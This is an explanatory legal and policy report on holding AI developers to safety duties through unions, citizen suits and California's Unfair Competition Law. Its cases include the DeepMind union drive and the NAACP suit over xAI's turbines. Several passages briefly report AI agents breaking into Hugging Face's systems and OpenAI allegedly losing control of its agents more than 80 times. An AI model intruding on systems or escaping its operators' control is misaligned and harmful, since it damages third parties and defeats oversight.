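| Compulsory subjects | Wages, hours and terms of employment | Pay, hours and holidays | Listed matters, including workplace safety rules and technology that monitors staff |
| Access to documents | Yes, if relevant; secrecy may require a compromise | No right to original documents | Yes, with a duty of confidentiality |
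| Right to call a strike | Yes, with limits | Yes, after a ballot | No |
| Senior staff | Excludes supervisors and managers | No general exclusion | Excludes senior executives |

German works councils have a duty to promote compliance with environmental rules at the workplace as well as rules that protect employees. This shows that a legislature can give staff representatives a role in protecting people outside the company. However, German law does not expressly require works councils to check whether an AI developer is meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act, and the largest American developers employ most of their researchers outside Germany.

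### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a leading AI developer is in London, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, where the organisers mainly object to military work. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the technology away from militaries and to put any human-level AI under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. In early 2025 Google dropped a policy against uses of AI that were likely to cause harm. More than 600 Google employees later signed a letter opposing classified work for the US military, but the company made a deal to do it anyway.

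In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts the vote in May, while Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, drawing on The Guardian, puts it in April. Only people who had already joined the CWU took part, though several headlines said that the staff had voted to unionise. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise.

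In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. Their letter gave management 10 working days to agree or enter mediated talks before the unions started the legal procedure, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. On 19 May DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to continue talking through Acas, a public conciliation service. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that the ballot had not yet taken place but would happen soon.

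Estimates of how many workers the unions would represent have grown. In May the CWU said more than 1,000 and Fortune said around 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The organisers hope that more than half of them will vote. If exactly half did, the unions could win with the votes of about a quarter of the staff, but management might doubt that the rest would support a strike.

The workers have made four main demands, few of which concern duties that a safety statute imposes.

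| Demand | Connection to a statutory safety duty |
|---|---|
| End the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries | Almost none; the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity |
| Restore the promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools | None, unless Google puts the promise in its safety framework |
| Create an independent ethics oversight body | Indirect; the body could check whether Google follows its framework |
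| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Indirect; staff could refuse to help release a model that lacked promised safeguards |

None of these demands would give the union incident logs or test results. Most would restore or replace voluntary promises that Google has abandoned and that no regulator can currently enforce.

Steinhorn reports that management considers staff legally entitled to negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over contracts and technologies. The default rule in British law largely supports this. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) made a similar point in May, adding that the union could still embarrass Google. Even if Google agreed to discuss ethics, British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and says it is binding. An individual right to refuse work could become enforceable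 through each person's employment contract, but an ethics body could not easily be enforced that way because it gives no particular employee anything to claim.

The workers can also act outside the bargaining procedure. A DeepMind employee said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that staff might stop work on improving Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, if talks failed. British unions can call a strike without recognition, but they must hold a ballot, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A strike over being assigned to military projects would probably be easier to defend in court than one over Google's choice of customers.

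Publicity led to one change that could help future whistleblowers. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union drive, resigned over military work and revealed that DeepMind's contracts banned negative statements about the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts too. Removing it could do more to expose safety problems than any of the four formal demands.

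Other recent ballots suggest that the unions could lose. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) reports that staff at Apple's shop in Cambridge voted 71 to 17 against recognising the CWU in March 2026, after a legal procedure that took more than a year. *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* (Kerr, 2026) reports that staff at the video game developer also rejected recognition in November. An earlier drive at Google UK, which Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* linked to layoffs, pay and disciplinary procedures, had not led to recognition by May 2026. Shop workers and game developers have different concerns from AI researchers, but these votes show that complaints about an employer do not always produce a majority for a union.

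Unions are gaining easier access to technology workers. In November 2026 Google agreed to let Prospect, another union, speak to its employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The deal covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it signed the deal to comply with new employment legislation.

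### Organising in the United States

American technology workers have mostly organised without formal recognition. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, accepts employees and contractors of Google's parent company, but it has not won the right to bargain for Google's workforce as a whole. It can publicise complaints and support members in legal disputes, but Google has no general duty to answer its requests for information.

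Contractors have had more success in union elections but less job security afterwards. In 2023, a group of YouTube Music workers employed through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to join the union. The NLRB found that Google was their joint employer, but Google refused to bargain while it challenged that finding in court. The workers lost their jobs when Google's contract with Cognizant ended in 2024, and a federal appeals court later dismissed the dispute as moot. Contractors who label data and test models for AI developers face the same risk, because a company can end their whole team's contract while a case about their rights is pending.

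### Do unions make regulation work better?

The most relevant evidence comes from mines and factories. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, controlling for differences such as size. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide partly because deaths are rare. Unionised mines also reported more minor injuries, probably because their workers were more willing to report them. A unionised AI company might likewise record more incidents than its competitors while being safer.

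David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) found that unionised American manufacturing plants were more likely to receive a safety inspection than comparable non-union plants, faced closer scrutiny during it, and paid higher penalties for violations. However, workers may form unions where conditions are already bad, which would explain some of the difference. A 2022 study by Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang reduced this problem by comparing workplaces where a union had barely won an election with those where it had barely lost. It also found more inspections, violations and penalties where the union had won.

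Unions in these industries work alongside inspectors. Federal officials must inspect every underground coal mine at least four times a year, and a miners' representative may accompany them. Unions make these inspections more productive by pointing out hazards and protecting workers who report them. California's officials make no routine visits to AI developers, so a union there would have to take its evidence to the attorney general and persuade the office to investigate.

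The other difference is who gets hurt. Miners who report a weak roof are protecting their own lives, while an AI catastrophe would mostly kill people who do not work for the developer. Evidence from jobs where the public bears the risk is mixed:

- Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Owen Thompson studied Californian hospitals between 1996 and 2005. Hospitals where nurses had voted for a union did better than those where a union had lost on 12 of 13 measures of patient health.
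- Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport studied sheriffs' deputies in Florida who gained the right to bargain collectively in 2003. Violent misconduct rose by about 40% relative to police departments whose officers already had that right.

The contrast probably arises because nurses and patients both benefit from more staff, whereas police unions often protect officers from discipline after complaints by the public. Unions at AI companies would face both situations. Safety testers who bargained for more colleagues and longer deadlines would also help the public. But if an engineer ignored an alert that a model was attacking another company, her union would have to defend her and might oppose releasing records of her mistake.

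### How much leverage do AI researchers have?

Few technology workers belong to unions. Steinhorn cites official US figures of 3.7% in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 10% across other industries, and attributes the difference partly to high pay and stock options. Owning equity also gives staff a reason to oppose a safety measure that delays a profitable model. This incentive is probably weaker at DeepMind than at a company that only develops AI, because DeepMind's staff hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other products.

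Some employees also identify strongly with their employer's mission. A DeepMind worker told Steinhorn that this was especially true of Anthropic, though some staff there were interested in organising over corporate governance. People who believe that their company must stay ahead of less careful rivals may see a strike as dangerous, because a union can block work at its own company but not at competitors. Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, gives this view some support. Google let its contract for the project lapse in 2019 after staff protested, and Lovely notes that Palantir took over the work.

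The organisers reply that companies cannot easily replace their researchers. Training a new one takes time, and the models may change in the meantime. According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years because it worries about people leaving. Petitions have not used this leverage, because the signatories keep working even if the company ignores them. A credible threat to stop improving Gemini would harm the company immediately.

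A strike's effect on safety would depend on which work stops. When nurses in New York State went on strike, deaths among patients admitted during the strike rose by about 18%, according to a 2012 study by Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner. A walkout by the staff who monitor an AI company's agents could likewise leave a dangerous incident unnoticed. In the "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have considered, participants would refuse only work expected to improve core products significantly. This avoids much of the risk, since monitoring and incident response could continue.

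This leverage may not last. Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to make themselves replaceable, and that their bargaining power will disappear first if they succeed. DeepMind's organisers give the same reason for unionising now. They could try to secure lasting rights while companies still need them, but a right to refuse a project protects the public only if the company needs the person who refuses. If an AI agent can do the work instead, the employee can still refuse, but the project goes ahead. A right to see test results, or a seat on a body that can delay a release, would stay useful for longer.

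## Could a citizen suit be used against an AI developer?

A citizen suit would let an outsider enforce a legal duty in court without the agreement of the company or the attorney general, whereas a union must win a contract term before it can enforce a safety promise. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not allow citizen suits. Most American environmental laws do, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is using the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision against xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres.

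### How citizen suits work

Congress put a citizen suit in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and a similar one in the Clean Water Act two years later. Beveridge & Diamond (2018), a law firm that wants to reform these suits, notes that every federal environmental statute except the pesticide act now provides for them, and that they have become advocacy groups' main tool for enforcing environmental law. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Citizen suits*, a case under the Clean Water Act has six steps:

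1. The plaintiff sends a notice to the alleged violator, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with enough detail to identify the limit and the violation.
2. The plaintiff waits 60 days, which gives the company time to comply and officials time to act. For a few kinds of violation, such as breaches of toxic pollutant standards, the plaintiff can sue at once.
3. If the EPA or the state has already gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violation, the plaintiff cannot bring a separate suit, but may join one in federal court.
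4. Otherwise the plaintiff sues and sends the complaint to the EPA and the US Attorney General. The EPA may join the case, and the government gets 45 days to examine any proposed consent judgment.
5. If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty for each day of violation. The penalties go to the US Treasury.
6. The court may order the company to pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal and expert costs.

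A successful plaintiff therefore receives no money beyond costs. This discourages people from suing for profit, but it also means a small organisation can rarely afford a case unless it expects to recover its costs.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows that a state's lawsuit does not always block a citizen suit. In 1992 environmental groups notified Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, that they would sue it for discharging too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw then asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the waiting period before the groups could sue. A federal court decided that the state had not prosecuted diligently, let the groups continue, and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800.

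Plaintiffs also have to sue while the violation continues. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not allow citizen suits over violations that are entirely in the past. Congress later changed the Clean Air Act to allow suits over repeated past violations.

### Proof from the defendant's own reports

A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit with a limit for each pollutant. It must measure its discharges and regularly report the results to the regulator. The reports are public, the company cannot withhold discharge data as trade secrets, and a knowingly false report is a crime. A plaintiff can often prove a violation by comparing the reported discharge with the permit limit. Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), the Ninth Circuit rejected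 a refinery's defence that sampling errors had made its reports overstate its discharges.

SB 53 gives outsiders much less to work with.

| Record | Content | Public? | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge report (Clean Water Act) | Measurements to compare with a fixed limit | Yes | Often the whole violation |
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The developer's own procedures and promises | Yes, with redactions | That a required topic is missing |
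| Transparency report (SB 53) | Facts about a model and summaries of risk assessments | Yes, with redactions | That a required item is missing, or whatever the developer chooses to admit |
| Critical safety incident report (SB 53) | The date of an incident, a short description and why it qualifies | No | That the developer reported it |

Incident reports would be poor evidence for a citizen suit even if California published them, although they look most like discharge reports. A discharge above the limit is itself a violation, but a critical safety incident is not. A developer breaks SB 53 by failing to report the incident on time, and if it never reports, plaintiffs have no report to use as evidence. According to the text in AGORA, the state's form must ask when the incident happened but need not ask when the developer discovered it, which is when the 15-day reporting period starts. A report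 therefore might not show whether it was late. A missing report from a factory is suspicious because factories must report even in months when nothing goes wrong, but an AI developer that has filed nothing may simply have had no incidents.

The duty to publish a transparency report provides the closest equivalent, because dated copies of two web pages can show that a developer released a model without publishing the report. No routine public record shows whether a developer followed its framework.

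### What the AI safety laws allow

An NGO that sued to make a developer comply with SB 53 would probably lose. The rule that only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties does not cover injunctions, so the NGO might argue that it can still seek one. But California courts recognise a private right of action only if the Legislature clearly intended one, and SB 53 expressly gives employees a claim for retaliation without giving anyone else a claim. New York's RAISE Act leaves less room for argument because it expressly creates no private right of action.

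California's lawmakers have let people sue over other AI risks. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a breach of that law can sue for an injunction, at least $1,000 per violation and legal fees. An NGO with no injury of its own cannot sue, so SB 243 creates a private right of action for victims rather than a citizen suit.

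An NGO may have a better chance suing the state than suing a developer. The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and California's courts offer a similar remedy against state agencies, the writ of mandate. If the Office of Emergency Services failed to produce its yearly summary of incidents, an NGO could ask a court to order one. The NGO could not use the writ to make the Office review reports from the public, because that review is optional.

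Even if the Legislature added the Clean Water Act's procedure to SB 53, a developer could often end a violation during the waiting period. Suppose the Midas Project had been able to notify OpenAI in February 2026 that it was using GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its framework. OpenAI could have spent the next 60 days adding them, which would have been good for safety. But it could also have deleted the disputed requirement. A factory cannot do this because it does not write its own permit, but SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes a justification. Under the rule in *Gwaltney*, the Midas Project would then have had no continuing violation to sue over.

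### Who has standing in federal court?

A plaintiff needs standing as well as a right of action. If Congress passed an AI safety law with a citizen-suit provision, the federal standing rules would apply. Three Supreme Court cases set out most of what a plaintiff would have to show to establish it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a conservation group challenged a decision not to apply part of the Endangered Species Act to American-funded projects abroad. Two of its members had travelled to see endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Court held that a plaintiff must show a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy it. The Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not waive these requirements.

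*Laidlaw* made the injury easier to show. The trial judge had found no proof that the mercury harmed the river, but the Supreme Court held that the relevant harm was to the plaintiffs, and that members who had stopped fishing and swimming there because of reasonable concerns about pollution had been harmed. It also accepted that penalties paid to the government can help a plaintiff by deterring further violations.

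The third case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a credit agency that wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Of the 8,185 people in the class, only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could sue over the false alerts. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the agency's files. A company's breach of a statute is therefore not enough by itself to let people sue, even if Congress has given them a right to do so.

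**A resident who fears a catastrophe** would probably lack standing. Suppose someone in San Francisco sues a developer for releasing a model without adequate tests for biological weapons risks. The release would harm her only if a criminal obtained the model, used it to make a weapon and attacked near her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a similar chain of possibilities as a basis for standing. It also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not imminent. Laidlaw's neighbours did not have to rely on such a chain because the company had already discharged mercury into the river.

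A small risk is sometimes enough to give a plaintiff standing to sue, if the plaintiff can measure it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed the use of an ozone-depleting chemical. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 sufficient because the group had almost half a million members, two to four of whom would be expected to develop cancer. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from a particular AI model with similar confidence.

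**An NGO denied a required report** has a better argument. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters had standing to seek financial information that they believed election law required a lobbying group to disclose. *TransUnion* left that decision in place but suggested that the plaintiff must show some further consequence of lacking the information. A watchdog that uses transparency reports to advise hospitals on which models to buy could point to advice it could not give without them. It could not rely only on the money it had spent investigating, because the Court rejected that kind of argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

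The NGO could still lose if the developer published the overdue report before the NGO sued. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file public reports on its hazardous chemicals. It filed them after an environmental group gave notice of its intent to sue but before the group did so. The Supreme Court found that the group had no standing, because penalties paid to the Treasury would not remedy the earlier lack of information. A federal citizen suit over missing AI reports could therefore get the reports published, but might seldom lead to penalties for having withheld them.

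**A company whose systems a model broke into** has the clearest injury. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion and replace stolen credentials. But it would have to connect that injury to the particular duty the developer breached. Any failure by OpenAI to report the attack to California would have come too late to cause it, but a failure to apply safeguards OpenAI had promised for its tests could have helped cause it. To get an injunction, Hugging Face would also have to show a real risk of another attack. California's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times would help show that risk, although few of those agents may have threatened Hugging Face.

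State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules, which matters because most American AI safety duties are in state law. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires warnings about toxic chemicals, lets any person sue in the public interest after giving 60 days' notice. The plaintiff does not have to show an injury and keeps a quarter of the penalty. If the Legislature added a similar clause to SB 53, the San Francisco resident could sue without showing that a catastrophe was likely to harm her. New York's courts are stricter in environmental cases, where they generally require harm different from that suffered by the public at large.

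### The suit over xAI's gas turbines

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the organisation and its Mississippi branch allege that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the air permits that federal law requires.

The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. It wants the court to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation a day from 1 August 2025, when the first turbines arrived, until the suit, the maximum penalty would be about $32 million. Under SB 53, a developer that ignored its safety framework for just as long might face a single penalty of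 up to $1 million, depending on how a court counted violations.

The NAACP could collect much of its evidence without entering the site:

- Emails from xAI's consultant to the state regulator listed the turbines and the dates on which they arrived.
- Aerial photographs from 31 October 2025 showed 18 turbines, and thermal images from the same day showed that at least nine were running.
- Satellite photographs from February, March and April 2026 showed at least 27.

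The law also made the evidence easier to interpret. A plant of this kind needs a permit if it has the potential to emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, whatever it actually emits. The plaintiffs estimated from the number and type of turbines that the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides. They then had to show only that xAI had no permit, and the company does not claim to have had one.

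A photograph could not show whether xAI had tested Grok for the ability to help build a weapon. Even if a plaintiff learned the test results, SB 53 sets no limit to compare them with. A comparable AI law would have to base violations on something visible, for example by forbidding companies to release a powerful model without a licence. A plaintiff could then prove a violation by showing that the company had released the model and had no licence, without knowing how dangerous the model was.

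To establish standing, the complaint follows the pattern of *Laidlaw* and describes people whose daily lives have changed in ways that a cleaner plant would reverse. One NAACP member, a nurse, lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple who live about five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo and invite relatives over less often because they worry about the pollution.

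xAI's main defence is that the turbines are "mobile" because they sit on trailers. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this in July 2025, four days after the company wrote to it, provided that the turbines stayed for less than a year. The EPA took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, but neither it nor the state sued. xAI has since expanded the plant to 69 turbines. The state let some of them run for another five months because permanent replacements with permits were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

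In June the Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the federal government join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. The department's lawyers cited national security, since the US military had used a version of Grok in operations in Iran. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* identifies this as the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* points out that the government had not brought its own enforcement case, the step that normally blocks a citizen suit.

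Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found that nothing in the Clean Air Act allows it to dismiss a citizen suit on its own authority. She wrote that Congress wanted individuals to be able to sue even if governments "for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms, adds that the Fifth Circuit, the region's appeals court, had already refused to pause the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit.

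On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the NAACP could sue under the Act. xAI had argued that citizen suits unconstitutionally take over the president's power to enforce the law. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she answered that such plaintiffs sue "on their own behalf, in their own name".

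The NAACP has not yet won, and the turbines have kept running. It asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May, and the court had not decided the request by the end of October. Mississippi's regulator said the 19 October ruling does not bind it because it is not a party to the case, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. The federal government asked for permission to appeal the ruling on 30 November (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

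An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has recently scrutinised standing and remedies in environmental citizen suits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The firm thinks a narrow ruling on the statute is more likely than a sweeping constitutional one. Such cases can also take many years. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas, and the full Fifth Circuit upheld a $14.25 million penalty only in 2024. At that pace, xAI would have replaced its temporary turbines long before a final judgment.

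Earlier pressure over a different xAI site, its first Memphis data centre, may have worked faster. xAI ran as many as 35 turbines there, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP sent a notice of intent to sue in June 2025, about two weeks before the county issued the permit, but xAI had applied for it in January, so the notice may have made little difference.

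If higher courts accept the government's argument, a citizen suit in a future federal AI law would be much less useful. Several leading developers supply the US military, so the government could cite national security in their cases too. Congress could expressly bar officials from ending private cases, but that would not help if the courts decided that the Constitution gives officials this power. A citizen suit under state law would avoid the problem, because the argument concerns the president's power to enforce federal law.

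### Complaints and consumer actions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. European data protection law gives complainants more power, because they can go to court if the authority ignores them.

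National authorities oversee AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees the general-purpose models behind them. Only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain to the Office about the model's provider. An NGO can still send the Office evidence, and could ask the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, to examine how the Office handled it. The NGO has a stronger basis for a formal complaint if the same company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the system.

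Consumer organisations can bring something closer to a citizen suit. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets organisations approved by a member state sue businesses that breach certain EU laws and harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to those laws. The organisation can seek an order to stop the breach without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it avoids the problem that defeated most of the plaintiffs in *TransUnion*. Member states may require the organisation to consult the company first, but it can sue if the breach continues two weeks after requesting consultation. The Clean Water Act requires 60 days' notice.

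It is less certain that a consumer body could use the directive to enforce the duties on the most capable models. A developer could argue that a missing risk assessment is not a consumer matter, or that only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. The consumer body could reply that Article 110 adds the whole Act to the directive, with no exception for those duties. It could also cite *Muñoz* (2002), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit importer must be able to sue a competitor for breaching an EU regulation on grape quality, even though public authorities also enforced it. No known ruling settles the point for AI. It would be much easier to sue over a chatbot that failed to tell people they were talking to a machine, but the duty to disclose this has little to do with catastrophic risk.

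Compensation would be harder to obtain than an order to stop. The directive does not create a right to damages, so consumers would need one under another EU or national law. The losing side also generally pays the winner's costs, which could make a small organisation hesitate to sue a developer with a large legal team.

The directive addresses the shortage of evidence by letting courts order disclosure. Once a consumer body has presented all the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the company or a third party to disclose more, subject to rules on confidentiality and proportionality. For example, a court might order a developer to produce a confidential safety report it had sent to the AI Office about a model. The consumer body would first need enough public evidence to persuade the court that the order was justified.

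## What happens when NGOs sue AI developers under general law?

SB 53 does not allow citizen suits, but an NGO may be able to get a similar result under California's older Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL lets some private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a business practice, even if the law that forbids the practice gives them no right to sue. In November 2026, four nonprofits and the state of California used it against AI developers within four days of each other.

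### How the Unfair Competition Law works

The UCL forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff needs only one of these grounds:

- **Unlawful.** The practice breaks some other law. Lawyers say that the plaintiff "borrows" the other law's rule and sues over the breach under the UCL.
- **Unfair.** A practice can be unfair even if no other law specifically forbids it. When the plaintiff is not a competitor, some courts weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, while others require a conflict with a policy that the Legislature has written into law.
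- **Fraudulent.** The practice is likely to deceive the public. A private plaintiff must usually have relied on the deception.

Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can win an injunction or restitution, which returns money or property that the defendant took from them. They cannot win damages. Hugging Face, for example, could not use the UCL to recover what it spent investigating the attack on its systems, because none of that money went to OpenAI. Only public officials can collect civil penalties. The UCL does not provide for legal fees, but a separate California statute lets courts award them when a suit produces a significant public benefit.

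Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Businesses complained that lawyers were filing frivolous suits without an injured client, and voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of" the practice. The loss can be very small, but someone who only fears a catastrophe has lost no money, and an organisation cannot rely on its members' losses.

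### How can an NGO lose money to an AI developer?

The California Supreme Court gave organisations a way to meet this requirement in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023). The insurer Aetna had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they referred too many patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours of staff time investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors and asking two state regulators to act. It sued about two years after it began this work.

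Aetna argued that its policy had cost the association nothing, since the association would have paid its staff the same salaries anyway. The court unanimously disagreed, because the association had lost the value of work its staff would otherwise have done. An organisation can sue if it was already pursuing a genuine mission, the practice threatened that mission, and it spent resources responding. Spending on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count. The court decided only that the association had enough evidence of a loss to continue, and did not rule on whether Aetna had broken the law.

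Evans contrasts two earlier cases. In one, an animal welfare group could sue a restaurant that kept serving foie gras, because the group's staff had spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce a ban. In the other, a bail agency could not sue when it had investigated a competitor to gather evidence for its own lawsuit.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could probably count the hours it spent warning the public and officials, but not any hours spent drafting a court complaint. OpenAI might object that watching AI companies is the group's normal work, but Aetna made a similar argument about the medical association and lost. The Midas Project would still need to show which other projects its staff had put aside.

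Developers may also ask California's courts to reconsider the rule. *Aetna* relied partly on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a US Supreme Court case about a housing group that had diverted resources to fight discrimination. The same court later read *Havens* narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Proposition 64 took its injury requirement from federal law, so a developer can argue that California should adopt the narrower reading. But *Aetna* interprets a California statute, and it binds the state's lower courts unless the California Supreme Court overrules it.

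### Could an NGO borrow SB 53?

Plaintiffs have used California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to sue over violations of statutes that only officials could enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group sue stores under the UCL for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors in violation of a criminal law. An NGO could likewise argue that a developer that ignores its safety framework breaks SB 53 and therefore commits an unlawful business practice.

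The developer would reply that only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The NGO could answer that it wants an injunction instead, and contrast SB 53 with California's Consumer Privacy Act, which expressly bars people from basing private suits under other laws on most breaches of the Act. SB 53 has no such express bar and preserves rights and remedies under existing law.

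The NGO seems to have the better argument, but a court might infer from SB 53's separate right of action for whistleblowers that the Legislature wanted no other private suits. No court is known to have decided the question.

If borrowing works, the easiest case would be over a missing transparency report, because an NGO can prove from public web pages that the report is missing. The developer could probably end that case by publishing the report. Borrowing would be more valuable in a case over a broken promise in a developer's framework, because discovery could give the NGO access to the company's internal records.

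### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The ban would also cover work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight, according to *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* (Legal Reader).

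The nonprofits allege that the companies violate three California policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. Athrappully reports that they also cite a state law that stops an AI developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Even with that law, the plaintiffs must still prove that the company did something wrong and that this caused the harm.

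A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over one directly only if they have suffered a special injury, different from the public's. The nonprofits instead use nuisance as part of their UCL claim, and hope that having diverted resources will count as enough of an injury there. A judge may object that this avoids a limit the Legislature intended.

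SB 53, California's frontier AI law, could also help the defendants. It requires companies to publish safeguards and report incidents, but does not require them to stop building better models. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that courts may not treat a practice as unfair if the Legislature has clearly permitted it. The nonprofits can reply that regulating an activity is different from permitting companies to do it dangerously, and that SB 53 leaves the companies' duties under other laws in place.

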